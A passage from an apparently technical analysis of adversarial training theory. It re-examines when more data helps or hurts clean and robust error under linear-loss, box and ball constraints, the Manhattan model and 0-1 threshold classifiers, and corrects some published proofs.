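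If ε is no larger than μ, the average clean accuracy rises with each added training example, just as the linear loss falls. Accuracy rises because each example makes a wrong-signed weight less likely and a right-signed weight no less likely, and replacing a wrong-signed weight with zero, or a zero with a right-signed weight, always raises (k₊ − k₋)/√(k₊ + k₋).

### Features of unequal quality

That argument fails when the features differ, because a weight with the correct sign can still reduce accuracy if the feature is noisy. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and another has mean 2 and standard deviation 10. The second feature has the larger mean but is nearly useless for classification.

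| Weights | Linear loss | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −3 | 61.8% |
| (1, 0) | −1 | nearly 100% |

Minimising the linear loss with weights between −1 and 1 selects the first classifier, (1, 1). More data does not help, because ordinary training and adversarial training with any budget below 1 both converge to these weights.

More data can even make the classifier less accurate. The next table gives averages over training sets for the same two features, with ε = 0.9 and W = 1.

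| n | Linear loss, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.16 | 57% | 55% |
| 36 | −2.41 | 69% | 60% |
| 400 | −2.97 | 62% | 62% |

As the training set grows from 36 to 400 examples, the linear loss improves but accuracy drops by seven points. In about a fifth of training sets at n = 36, the average of the noisy feature falls within the budget, so adversarial training drops the feature and the resulting classifier is almost perfect. By n = 400 this hardly ever happens. So when ε is below every mean, clean error can still rise with more data, even though the double descent theorem fails for the linear loss.

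Dividing each feature by its standard deviation would fix this example, since the means become 10 and 0.2 and equal weights then give nearly perfect accuracy. But it also changes the adversary's budget from 0.9 in the original units to 9 for the first feature and 0.09 for the second.

### Changing the constraint on the weights

Both theorems bound each weight separately, ‖w‖∞ ≤ W, which restricts the weight vector to a box whose corners are the vectors with every weight equal to ±W. Dobriban and colleagues instead bound the Euclidean length, ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, which restricts it to a ball. The two constraints produce different trained classifiers even though the loss and the adversary are the same.

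For any vector a, consider the problem

maximise ⟨w,a⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ subject to ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

As under the box constraint, each nonzero weight takes the sign of its aⱼ, and features with |aⱼ| ≤ ε can get zero weight. For the remaining features the objective is Σⱼ (|aⱼ| − ε)|wⱼ|, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a weighted sum under a length limit is largest when the weights are proportional to the coefficients |aⱼ| − ε. The solution is therefore

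w = η(a)/‖η(a)‖₂, where η(a)ⱼ = sign(aⱼ) · max(|aⱼ| − ε, 0).

The operation η, called soft-thresholding, moves every entry towards zero by ε and stops at zero. If no entry exceeds ε in size, η(a) is the zero vector, so the formula would divide by zero. In that case, w = 0 is a solution.

Setting a to the training average u gives adversarial training with the linear loss under the ball constraint. The box and ball constraints keep the same features, but the box weights them all equally, while the ball gives almost no weight to a feature that barely exceeds the budget.

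### The best linear rule against an ℓ∞ adversary

Setting a to the true mean μ gives the linear classifier with the lowest robust error in the balanced Gaussian model. Robust error does not depend on the length of w, so we can fix ‖w‖₂ = 1. Minimising the error then means maximising ⟨w,μ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁, the problem just solved. The best weights are proportional to η(μ), and their robust error is Φ(−‖η(μ)‖₂/σ).

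With the ball constraint, adversarial training estimates this rule by replacing the true mean with the training average. The estimate converges to the rule as n grows, so minimising the linear loss leads to the lowest robust error. With the box constraint, minimising the linear loss generally does not lead to the lowest robust error, even with unlimited data.

Suppose one feature has mean 2, sixteen have mean 0.5, all have σ = 1, and ε = 0.4. With unlimited data the results are:

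| Constraint | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Ordinary or adversarial | 99.2% | 78.1% |
| Ball | Ordinary | 99.8% | 92.1% |
| Ball | Adversarial | 99.2% | 95.0% |

Changing the constraint from the box to the ball raises robust accuracy by 14 points without adversarial training, and adversarial training under the ball constraint adds another three. Under the box constraint, ordinary and adversarial training produce the same classifier whenever ε is below every mean, because both give every feature full weight. Chen and colleagues prove that the cross generalization gap then closes, but adversarial training does not improve robustness. Under the ball constraint the gap remains, and the adversarially trained classifier makes fewer robust errors but about three times as many clean errors as the ordinary one (0.76% against 0.23%).

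The optimality of soft-thresholding depends on several conditions:

- At least one mean must exceed ε in size. Otherwise ⟨w,μ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ is never positive, and no linear classifier with its cut-off at zero has a robust error below 50%.
- The noise must be independent across features, with equal variance. If the variances differ, the same derivation gives weights proportional to η(μ)ⱼ/σⱼ². In the two-feature example with ε = 0.9, that rule has a robust accuracy of 84%, and plain soft-thresholding has 54%.
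- The classes must be balanced for the cut-off to be zero. Dobriban and colleagues show that if the positive class has probability π and σ = 1, the best weights are still η(μ), but the score must exceed ½ ln((1 − π)/π) for a positive label.

Their theorem compares only linear classifiers. For balanced classes, they cite earlier work based on optimal transport as showing that no nonlinear classifier does better. For unbalanced classes, they prove optimality among all classifiers only for the case where a single feature has a nonzero mean.

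The formula also helps interpret a simulation in the same paper. Dobriban and colleagues train with the linear loss under the ball constraint on five features, each with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and find that the difference between robust and clean error stays large as n grows. This is expected even when training succeeds. At a budget of 0.3, for instance, the best linear classifier has a clean error of 13% and a robust error of 33%, so a learner that converges to it will still have a difference of about 20 points.

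### The "unhinged" loss

Earlier work without an adversary already showed the role of the constraint. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, studied the loss 1 − z, which is the linear loss plus a constant. They called it the unhinged loss because it is the hinge loss without the floor at zero, and proposed it for training data in which each label has the same chance of being flipped. They note that others had used the loss before, and that under a ball constraint it produces a classifier that was already known. The weight vector of this classifier is proportional to the average of yx, and for balanced classes it assigns each point to the class with the nearer mean.

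The unhinged loss is classification-calibrated, meaning that its minimiser gives the same labels as the most accurate classifier possible. The proof lets the score be any function of x with values between −B and B. The best such function outputs B wherever the positive label is more likely and −B wherever the negative one is. A linear score usually cannot do this because its magnitude grows with distance from the boundary, so the guarantee does not cover linear scores.

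A three-point example from their appendix shows that the linear loss can be lower for a classifier that makes an error than for one that makes none. The points (1, 2) and (1, −4) are positive, the point (−1, 1) is negative, and all three are equally likely. The weights (1, 0) classify them perfectly. The average of yx is (1, −1), and using it as the weights gives the first point a score of −1, which is an error. The second point's score of 5 outweighs that error in the average. Minimising the linear loss under the box constraint ‖w‖∞ ≤ 1 also gives (1, −1). Limiting the scores themselves fixes the problem. If |⟨w,x⟩| may not exceed 1 at any of the three points, a high score on one point cannot make up for an error on another, and the minimiser is (1, 0).

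The linear loss is also closer to common practice than it looks. van Rooyen and colleagues show that a support vector machine with a strong enough penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂² has the same solution as the unhinged loss with that penalty. If no input is longer than R, λ ≥ R² is enough. The weights are then so small that no signed score exceeds 1, the point above which the hinge loss is flat.

The argument extends to adversarial training because the adversary only lowers the scores. At w = 0 the average hinge loss is 1, so the minimiser must satisfy (λ/2)‖w‖₂² ≤ 1. If λ ≥ 2R², where R is the length of the longest training input, every signed score is at most 1. The hinge loss therefore equals 1 minus the worst-case score. The solution is exactly η(u)/λ, so a heavily penalised support vector machine trained against an ℓ∞ adversary is a soft-thresholded mean.

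### Which results hold for accuracy

In the remaining case under the box constraint, the perturbation budget ε exceeds every feature's mean. With unlimited data, adversarial training drops every feature, so the clean error tends to 50% whatever the noise levels. More data therefore eventually hurts accuracy, but accuracy and the linear loss can start to worsen at different sample sizes. With 100 features, μ = 0.2, σ = 1 and ε = 0.24, the linear loss is lowest at n = 25, while accuracy peaks at about 89% near n = 36 and then falls to about 75% at n = 900.

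The table applies to training under the box constraint used by Chen and colleagues and Min and colleagues. It uses a corrected version of their formula for the trained classifier.

| Result for the clean linear loss | Clean error, one feature | Clean error, equal features | Clean error, unequal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training never does better than ordinary training | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
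| With ε below every mean, more data always helps | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| With ε below every mean, the gap closes in the limit | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| With ε above every mean, more data eventually hurts | Holds | Holds, with a different turning point | Holds |

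## Training on the 0-1 loss with a step-function boundary

The classifiers in the last two sections mostly came from training on the linear loss, even when they were evaluated by error rate. Min and colleagues also prove a theorem that uses the 0-1 loss for both training and testing, in a toy problem they built called the Manhattan model. The learner minimises errors on perturbed training points and is tested on clean points. Depending on the perturbation budget ε, the adversarially trained classifier either makes no errors on clean points at any sample size or makes more errors, on average, with each added example.

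The theorem holds, apart from a missing factor of ½ in its proof, but it covers only clean error. Robust error falls over the same sample sizes where clean error rises, and the shape of both curves depends heavily on the tie-break rule.

### The model

Each input is a point (s, t) in the plane. Its position s is a whole number from 1 to N, and its height t is μ if the label is positive and −μ if it is negative. The 2N possible inputs, one from each class at every position, are equally likely.

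A classifier is a boundary f(s) that labels points above it positive, points below it negative, and points exactly on it by a coin toss. The boundary is a step function, which is flat on each of finitely many intervals and can jump between them. Any boundary whose height at each of the N positions lies strictly between −μ and μ makes no clean errors, including the horizontal line f = 0.

The adversary can move a point by less than ε both horizontally and vertically, so it can reach anywhere in an open square of side 2ε around the point. Because ε ≤ ½, the squares at neighbouring positions don't overlap. A step function can take a different height over each of these squares, so the learner can solve every position separately. If the boundary had to be a straight line, or could have only a few steps, the positions would constrain each other, and minimising the 0-1 loss would again require a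 combinatorial search. Min and colleagues also assume μ < ¼, so some values of ε lie between 2μ and ½, where clean error rises.

(Their lemma about the trained classifier assumes ε < ½, while the theorem allows ε = ½. This does no harm. At ε = ½ neighbouring squares share an edge, but the adversary cannot reach the edge.)

Many boundaries make the same number of training errors, so the model needs a tie-break rule. Min and colleagues choose the boundary with the smallest ℓ₁ norm, which is the total area between the boundary and the line f = 0. They add λ times this area to the number of training errors and let λ shrink to zero. They prove that any sufficiently small λ gives the same result as minimising errors first and area second. The boundary never needs more area than 2ε|ε − μ| per position. With N = 10, μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the total is at most 1.2, so for λ below about 0.42 the whole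 penalty is less than half an error, and reducing the area never makes up for an extra training error.

### Solving one position

The adversary can lower a positive training point at position j to any height above μ − ε, so the classifier withstands every attack on it only if the boundary is at or below μ − ε everywhere from j − ε to j + ε. For a negative training point at the same position, the boundary must be at or above ε − μ.

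When ε ≤ μ, a height of 0 meets both conditions and gives zero area, so the learner chooses f = 0 everywhere, whatever the training data.

When ε > μ, the squares around the two points overlap and no height meets both conditions. The learner meets the condition for the class with more training examples at that position, because this results in fewer errors, and moves the boundary only as far as needed to do so.

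| Training examples at the position | Height if ε ≤ μ | Height if ε > μ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Only positive, or more positive than negative | 0 | −(ε − μ) |
| Only negative, or more negative than positive | 0 | ε − μ |
| Equal numbers of both | 0 | Either −(ε − μ) or ε − μ |

The last row shows that the penalty does not always make the minimiser unique, as Min and colleagues intend it to. The two remaining choices have the same clean error, so this does not affect the theorem. (Strictly, the rule must also exclude spikes of zero width. They add no area but could change the label of a test point.)

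Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, and the only training example is the positive point at position 4. Before training, the boundary f = 0 labels all 20 points correctly, but the adversary could push the training point from a height of 0.1 down to almost −0.2 and cause an error. The learner therefore lowers the boundary to −0.2 between 3.7 and 4.3. The clean negative point at position 4 has a height of −0.1, so it is now above the boundary and gets the wrong label.

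With ε = 0.15, the learner would lower the boundary only to −0.05, and the negative point at −0.1 would still be below it.

### Clean error

The theorem follows from comparing the step height with μ. When ε > μ, the boundary at a position with training examples is ε − μ away from zero. If ε < 2μ, this distance is less than μ, so the boundary still runs between the two clean points and labels both correctly. If ε > 2μ, the boundary lies beyond one of the points and mislabels only that one. At positions without training examples, the boundary stays at 0 and there are no clean errors.

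For ε < 2μ, then, clean error is 0 at every n. For 2μ < ε ≤ ½, it is half the expected share of positions that appear in the training set. One example misses a given position with probability 1 − 1/N, and n independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. Therefore

clean error = ½ [ 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ ].

Going from n to n + 1 examples adds (1 − 1/N)ⁿ / (2N) to the clean error. This is the probability that the new example falls on a position not yet in the training set, (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, times the error added by one more wrong point, 1/(2N). The increase is positive at every n if there are at least two positions. With N = 1, the first example brings the error to 50%, where it stays.

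The theorem does not cover ε = 2μ. In that case the boundary passes exactly through one of the two clean points, and that point is equally likely to get either label. Clean error therefore rises half as fast, towards 25%.

In the preprint's appendix, Min and colleagues write the error as 1 − E[Z]/N, where Z is the number of positions that do not appear in the training set. This is the expected share of positions that do appear, and it needs a factor of ½ because, as they note in the same proof, the classifier gets only one of the two classes wrong at such a position. With N = 10 and n = 100, their formula gives an error of nearly 100%, but the classifier in the model gets about half the points right. The missing factor doubles the height of the curve but does not change its direction.

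### Robust error

Robust error follows from the same table of cases. For ε ≤ μ it is zero, because f = 0 withstands every attack. For ε > μ, a position with training examples has one point that is safe from the adversary and one that is not. At a position without training examples the boundary is at 0, and the adversary can push either point across it. The robust error is therefore ½ at positions in the training set and 1 at the others, which gives

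robust error = 1 − ½ [ 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ ].

For N = 10 and a budget between 2μ and ½, the two error rates are:

| n | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 32.6% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 43.9% | 56.1% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

More data thus lowers robust error, which adversarial training is meant to minimize, but raises clean error. For budgets between μ and 2μ, robust error falls in exactly the same way as data is added, but clean error stays at zero.

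In the Manhattan model, robust error cannot go below 50% once ε > μ. This follows from the main theorem of *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019), which gives the lowest robust error of any classifier when the classes are balanced. Two points from opposite classes are indistinguishable if the adversary can turn them into the same input, in which case any classifier gets at most one of them right. Let C be the share of distinguishable pairs when the points of one class are paired with those of the other to make that share as small as possible. The lowest robust error is then (1 − C)/2. When ε > μ, the two points at each position in the Manhattan model form an indistinguishable pair, so C = 0 and the lowest robust error is ½.

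A classifier that labels every input positive achieves this. The adversarially trained classifier approaches it from above, and for N = 10 it needs 38 examples to come within one percentage point. In general, it needs about N ln(1/(2δ)) examples to come within δ.

The two columns of the table add up to 100% at every n, which is the best any classifier can do when ε > 2μ. The two clean points at a position are 2μ apart, so each lies inside the other's square. A classifier that labels the positive point correctly under every attack must label that point's whole square positive, including the clean negative point. Each point that is safe from the adversary therefore means a clean error on its partner, so the clean and robust error rates of any classifier add up to at least 100%. Each new position in the training set moves the learner from perfect clean accuracy and no robustness towards 50%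 on both, while the sum stays at 100%.

Min and colleagues therefore find that the drop in performance comes from the perturbation budget, not from anything specific to the training procedure. The sample size determines how much performance has dropped.

### How much the tie-break rule contributes

The learner starts with no clean errors because the tie-break rule puts the boundary at 0 wherever there are no data, and 0 is the true boundary. For ε > 2μ, data can only move the learned boundary away from the true one. The 0-1 loss does not favour 0 over other heights at positions without examples, because the boundary's height there does not affect the training loss.

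Suppose the learner instead fills each gap by copying the height from the nearest position with examples, which is a natural choice. For ε > 2μ, one example then brings clean error to 50% everywhere, and it stays there, so the rise in the theorem disappears. The same example brings robust error to its minimum of 50%, whereas the smallest-area rule needed 38 examples to get within one percentage point of that. Setting the boundary far below both points wherever there are no data has the same effect on clean error for ε > 2μ, because one of the two points is wrong at every position, with or without examples.

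The table gives the clean error of five rules at n = 1, 10 and 100, for N = 10 and μ = 0.1. The random rule draws each missing height uniformly between −1 and 1. At every position, including those with examples, the last rule uses the lowest height of at least −1 that minimises training errors.

| Tie-break rule | Clean error, ε = 0.05 | Clean error, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest area (Min and colleagues) | 0%, 0%, 0% | 5.0%, 32.6%, 50.0% |
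| Copy the nearest position with examples | 0%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Far below both points where there are no examples | 45.0%, 17.4%, 0.0% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Random height where there are no examples | 40.5%, 15.7%, 0.0% | 45.5%, 48.3%, 50.0% |
| Lowest allowed height everywhere | 47.5%, 29.9%, 0.3% | 50%, 50%, 50% |

The zero-error half of the theorem also depends on the rule. With ε = 0.05, a position with only positive examples allows any boundary height up to 0.05. A boundary at −1 fits those examples but misclassifies the negative point. The lowest-height rule misclassifies that point until the sample includes a negative example at the position, so its clean error is ½(1 − 1/(2N))ⁿ.

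For budgets between μ and 2μ, that rule's clean error never reaches zero. The boundary passes between the two points without causing errors where negative examples are in the majority, but it drops to −1 where positive examples are. With unlimited data, each case occurs at about half the positions, so the clean error tends to 25%.

Some of the theorem survives any reasonable change of rule. For ε > 2μ, every position with examples has a clean error of exactly ½, because a boundary that protects one point must mislabel the other. No boundary of this kind can have a clean error above ½ at any position. If e is the average clean error at positions without examples, the total is

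½ − (½ − e)(1 − 1/N)ⁿ.

As long as the tie-breaking rule fills gaps the same way at every n, this expression rises with n if e is below ½ and stays constant if e equals ½. More data therefore never improves clean accuracy in this regime, whichever rule is used, and its limit is always 50%. Accuracy falls by a total of 50 percentage points under the smallest-area rule, by five under the random rule, and not at all under the other three.

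### Whether the regimes are an artefact of the linear loss

Min and colleagues conclude that the weak and strong regimes are "not solely an artifact of the linear loss". They are right that a strong regime can exist without the linear loss, because the Manhattan model does not use that loss and its clean error still rises with n under a tie-break rule that they state in full. In the abstract, they also claim to prove that more data "always hurts" under large perturbations. This is true of the smallest-area rule, but the strongest claim that holds for all five rules in the table is that more data "never helps".

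The weak regime matches less closely. More data lowers the linear loss in that regime, but clean error in the Manhattan model is zero from the start, so more data cannot lower it. Under the far-below and random rules, clean error falls for a small budget. Those rules would have given a better analogue of the weak regime, but the curve in the strong regime would have been flat or nearly flat. The published medium regime also has no counterpart, because clean error never follows the pattern of falling, rising and then falling again.

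The two strong regimes share a cause. Bhagoji and colleagues prove for the balanced Gaussian mixture that an ℓ∞ adversary whose budget is at least as large as every mean can shift both classes onto the same centre, so that no classifier has a robust error below 50%. Adversarial training with the linear loss then discards every feature, while in the Manhattan model it misclassifies one class at each position. In both cases the classifier converges to a solution that is optimal for the robust problem but no better than a constant guess on clean points. The Manhattan model needs a budget of 2μ instead of μ for this to happen, because its clean points have no noise around them and the boundary can move some distance without reaching any of them.

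Learning curves can also rise without an adversary. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) proves that linear models trained on the hinge, squared or absolute loss can get worse on that loss as the training set grows, and that this can happen at any sample size. The paper distinguishes this from "dipping", where a classifier has its lowest expected error rate at some finite sample size and is worse with unlimited data. It attributes dipping to the combination of a model class that lacks the best classifier and a mismatch between the training loss and the test loss.

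The Manhattan curve for ε > 2μ is an extreme case of dipping, with its best point at n = 0. Here the class contains a perfect classifier for clean points, f = 0, so the mismatch between perturbed training points and clean test points is enough to cause dipping by itself. When the test points are also perturbed, the learner resembles the "memorize" rule, which Loog and colleagues give as an example of good behaviour. That rule predicts the majority label at inputs it has seen and a default label elsewhere, and its expected error rate never rises with more data, whatever the distribution.

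It is unclear how often real data would meet the condition ε > 2μ, which requires that a small perturbation can turn a clean input into a genuine input of the other class, as if changing a photograph of a stop sign into an actual photograph of a speed-limit sign. Bhagoji and colleagues looked for a weaker kind of overlap, pairs of images that the adversary can make identical by changing both. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in CIFAR10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the classes were so well separated that Bhagoji and colleagues found the resulting bounds uninteresting and moved them to an appendix. A larger sample might contain closer pairs, but these datasets are very different from a model in which every point has such a close match in the other class.

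*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), one of the papers Min and colleagues cite for realistic budgets, compares the clean accuracy of adversarially and ordinarily trained models as the training set grows. With little data, adversarial training acts somewhat like data augmentation and sometimes helps, particularly on MNIST. With enough data, the adversarially trained models are less accurate than the ordinary ones. This reversal, like a change in the cross generalization gap, does not by itself show that more data harmed either model. The Manhattan model cannot reproduce the early benefit because, under the smallest-area rule, ordinary training makes no clean errors at any sample size.

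## Threshold classifiers and why the 0-1 minimiser is hard to analyse

In the Manhattan model, inputs lie at a few fixed points, so the learner can solve the problem separately at each one. This no longer works with Gaussian noise, even for a threshold classifier on a single feature. Min and colleagues trained this classifier on the adversarial 0-1 loss and measured its clean error in simulations. They did not prove a theorem about the learning curves, but the population robust error explains most of what they found.

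### The adversary as a shift

The data come from the balanced Gaussian mixture with a single feature. A classifier with threshold w labels x positive if x > w. The adversary's best attack moves each positive point left by the full budget ε and each negative point right by ε. This is true for every w, so adversarial training is the same as ordinary training on the shifted points x′ = x − yε.

If w lies to the left of all the shifted points, the classifier labels everything positive and gets only the negative examples wrong. As w moves right, it gains an error each time it passes a shifted positive point and loses one each time it passes a shifted negative point. With n₋ negative examples,

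training errors at w = n₋ + Σᵢ yᵢ · 1[x′ᵢ < w],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (The proof in the preprint by Min and colleagues omits n₋, which does not affect where the minimum is.) The training loss is therefore a staircase with one step per example, and its minimisers fill whole intervals between neighbouring points.

Take five training points, with negatives (N) at −1.4 and −0.2 and positives (P) at 0.6, 1.1 and 2.0. They divide the line into six intervals.

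| Budget ε | Shifted points, left to right | Training errors in the six intervals | Best thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N −1.4, N −0.2, P 0.6, P 1.1, P 2.0 | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | Between −0.2 and 0.6 |
| 0.5 | N −0.9, P 0.1, N 0.3, P 0.6, P 1.5 | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 | Between −0.9 and 0.1, or between 0.3 and 0.6 |
| 1.5 | P −0.9, P −0.4, N 0.1, P 0.5, N 1.3 | 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | Anything below −0.9 |

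At ε = 0.5 the minimisers form two intervals, with worse thresholds between them. At ε = 1.5 the learner can do no better than label all five shifted points positive.

The clean error of a threshold is

clean error = ½ Φ( (w − μ)/σ ) + ½ Φ( (−w − μ)/σ ),

which is lowest at w = 0 and grows as w moves away from 0 in either direction. If μ = σ = 1, the thresholds that tie at ε = 0.5 have clean errors from 15.9% (at 0) to 24.4% (near −0.9). At ε = 1.5 the tied thresholds range from 24.4% to 50%.

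### The simulated learning curves

Min and colleagues set μ = σ = 1 and tried two tie-break rules. One picks a threshold at random from the minimising interval, or takes the outermost shifted point if the interval is unbounded. The other picks the interval's closest threshold to 0, which is the best choice in hindsight but requires knowing the distribution.

For budgets up to about 0.5, clean error fell with more data, at least from the third example on. For budgets between 0.7 and 1.0, it rose and then fell. For budgets above the signal μ = 1, it rose. These patterns appeared under both rules, so they do not come from an unlucky choice within an interval.

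With one feature, the corrected linear-loss classifier never produces the middle pattern. The two classifiers differ in what they learn as well as in their training loss. The one-feature linear classifier has its cut-off fixed at 0 and learns only which side is positive, whereas the threshold classifier is given the positive side and learns where to cut.

### Explaining the curves from the robust error

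The shift moves the centre of the positive class from μ to μ − ε and that of the negative class from −μ to −(μ − ε). The robust error of a threshold is therefore the clean error formula with μ − ε in place of μ:

robust error = ½ Φ( (w − (μ − ε))/σ ) + ½ Φ( (−w − (μ − ε))/σ ).

If ε < μ, this is lowest at w = 0, which is also the best threshold for clean points. With unlimited data, adversarial training then gives the best clean error that any threshold can achieve.

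If ε > μ, the shifted classes swap sides, and w = 0 becomes the worst threshold. Robust error falls towards 50% as w goes to ±∞, where the classifier gives every point the same label. More data therefore drives clean error towards 50% as well.

Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, derives conditions that identify the same turning point. (An adversarial Bayes classifier is one with the lowest possible robust error for a given distribution.) Let p₁ and p₀ be the densities of the positive and negative classes, each multiplied by the probability of its class. At a boundary point a with the positive region on its right, an optimal classifier must satisfy

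p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε) and p₁′(a + ε) ≥ p₀′(a − ε).

For the two Gaussians, a = 0 satisfies the equation for every ε by symmetry, but it satisfies the inequality only when ε ≤ μ.

The next table uses μ = σ = 1. The clean error after one example is exact for the random tie-break rule, which puts the threshold at the single shifted point.

| Budget ε | Robust error at w = 0 | Lowest robust error | Clean error, n = 1 | Clean error, unlimited data |
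|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 28.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.9 | 46.0% | 46.0% | 24.0% | 15.9% |
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 24.0% | About 29% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 50.0% | 25.3% | 50.0% |

At ε = 0.9, the best threshold has a robust error only four points lower than a constant guess. Moving the threshold from 0 to 1 raises robust error by just 1.6 points, from 46.0% to 47.6%, but clean error by ten points, from 15.9% to 26.1%. A difference of 1.6 points is too small to detect reliably with a small training set, so training on one often produces a threshold that does poorly on clean data.

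Comparing w = 0 with a constant guess gives an estimate of how much data the learner needs. Their training errors differ by ½ − Φ(−(μ − ε)/σ) in expectation, plus noise from random sampling. The expected difference reaches one standard deviation of this noise at about 13 examples for ε = 0.5, 35 for ε = 0.7 and 314 for ε = 0.9, which explains why the bad stretch lasts longer as ε approaches μ.

At ε = μ both shifted classes have the same distribution, so the position of a shifted point gives no information about its label. As the threshold moves from left to right, the number of training errors therefore follows a random walk, going up or down by one at each point with equal probability. The minimum of a random walk is more likely to be near one of the ends than in the middle (the arcsine law), so the trained threshold is often far from 0, however large n is. Averaging the clean error over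 the arcsine distribution gives about 29%, compared with 24.0% for one training example.

For ε just below μ, the learning curve stays close to this one until the sample is large enough to reveal the small difference between the classes. Clean error then falls towards 15.9%. So for budgets close enough to μ, the rise and later fall follow from the random walk. The evidence that this pattern begins at around ε = 0.7 comes only from the simulation.

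As in the Manhattan model, more data lowers robust error but raises clean error under a strong adversary. For ε = 1.5, robust error falls from 63% at n = 1 to 50% with unlimited data, while clean error rises from 25.3% to 50%. The low initial clean error depends on how the learner handles unbounded intervals. With one example, the minimising interval is always unbounded, and both of Min and colleagues' rules choose a threshold no farther out than the shifted point. If a rule instead gave every input the same label in this case, clean error would start at 50% and could not rise.

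### Why the threshold converges slowly

For ε < μ the trained threshold converges to 0, but more slowly than most statistical estimates. *Cube Root Asymptotics* (Kim and Pollard, 1990) proves a general limit theorem for estimators whose error shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). *Asymptotics in Empirical Risk Minimization* (Mohammadi and van de Geer, 2005) applies this theorem to classifiers that minimise the 0-1 training loss.

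The exponent comes from comparing the excess error of a wrong threshold with the noise in the training error. Suppose the trained threshold is at distance δ from the best one.

1. The population error is flat at its minimum, so the wrong threshold costs an amount proportional to δ².
2. The two thresholds give different labels only to the points between them. There are about nδ such points, up to a constant.
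3. Each of these points changes the difference in training errors by plus or minus one. The difference in the number of errors therefore fluctuates by about √(nδ), and the difference in error rate by about √(δ/n).
4. The learner prefers the wrong threshold only if this noise outweighs the cost. The two are equal when δ² = √(δ/n), which gives δ = n^(−1/3).

The excess error is proportional to δ², so it shrinks like n^(−2/3).

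With a smooth loss, moving the threshold by δ changes the loss of nearly every point by an amount proportional to δ. The noise in the average is then about δ/√n, much smaller than the 0-1 loss's √(δ/n) when δ is small. Setting the excess δ² equal to δ/√n gives δ = n^(−1/2) and an excess of n^(−1). To cut the excess tenfold, a learner needs ten times as much data with the smooth loss and about 32 times as much with the 0-1 loss.

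The constants also matter, especially under attack. Mohammadi and van de Geer give the limiting distribution of the trained threshold. One can use it to estimate how many examples reduce the threshold's root-mean-square error to 0.1 when μ = σ = 1. For comparison, the last column uses the midpoint between the two class averages, whose error shrinks at the usual n^(−1/2) rate.

| Budget ε | Examples needed, 0-1 training | Examples needed, halfway point |
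|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,200 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 6,100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 136,000 | 100 |

The adversary shifts the two averages by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the halfway point between them does not move. For 0-1 training, a larger budget flattens the robust error around its minimum without reducing the noise, which makes the minimum harder to find.

This comparison favours averaging, since the halfway point is the best threshold only because the two Gaussians have equal variance and equal probability. If one class were more spread out, the halfway point would converge just as fast, but to the wrong threshold. *Optimal Third Root Asymptotic Bounds in the Statistical Estimation of Thresholds* (Merkl and Mohammadi, 2007) drops the parametric model and assumes only that the two class densities are smooth and cross once, at an angle. It shows that over any open set of such distributions,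 no estimator of the crossing point converges faster than n^(−1/3), and no excess error shrinks faster than n^(−2/3). The slow cube-root rate is therefore partly due to assuming little about the data.

Merkl and Mohammadi construct an estimator that starts from a first guess and fits regression lines to the densities near it. It has the same rate as 0-1 training but is more accurate for large samples, and they recommend it where the smoothness assumptions seem reasonable.

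The cube-root rate also depends on how the label probabilities behave near the best threshold. Let η(x) be the probability of a positive label at x and g(x) the density of the inputs. Mohammadi and van de Geer suppose that |1 − 2η(x)|·g(x) grows at least like |x − w*|^κ near the best threshold w*, and find:

| κ | Behaviour near the best threshold | Threshold error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
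| 0 | Label probabilities jump | n^(−1) | n^(−1) |
| 1 | Label probabilities cross ½ at an angle | n^(−1/3) | n^(−2/3) |
| 2 | Label probabilities flatten out at ½ | n^(−1/5) | n^(−3/5) |

If the labels change abruptly at the threshold, 0-1 training locates it faster than the usual n^(−1/2) rate, because the label of each nearby point is informative about which side of the threshold the point is on. The Gaussian mixture with ε < μ has κ = 1. The cube-root theorem does not apply when ε ≥ μ, since it requires a unique best threshold in the interior of the allowed range. At ε = μ all thresholds are equally good, and for ε > μ the best ones are at infinity.

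Tie-breaks matter much less in this theory than in the five-point example. Mohammadi and van de Geer's results hold for any choice among the tied minimisers. With 1,000 unperturbed examples and μ = σ = 1, neighbouring points near 0 are about 0.004 apart, far less than the trained threshold's typical error of about 0.13. In the Manhattan model, by contrast, the learning curves depend heavily on the tie-break rule.

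These are limits for large n, so they do not give the whole learning curve. With the linear loss, the average of yx is normally distributed, which gives exact curves. The 0-1 minimiser depends on the order of all the shifted points, and its limiting distribution is that of the location of the lowest point of a random path added to a parabola. We cannot easily derive from this the exact distribution at a given n, or whether the learning curve rises or falls.

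### More than one feature

With one feature, the computation is easy because the learner only has to sort the shifted points and check n + 1 intervals. The number of possible labellings grows very quickly as features are added. For 100 points in general position in ten dimensions, linear classifiers without an intercept can produce about 3.8 trillion different labellings.

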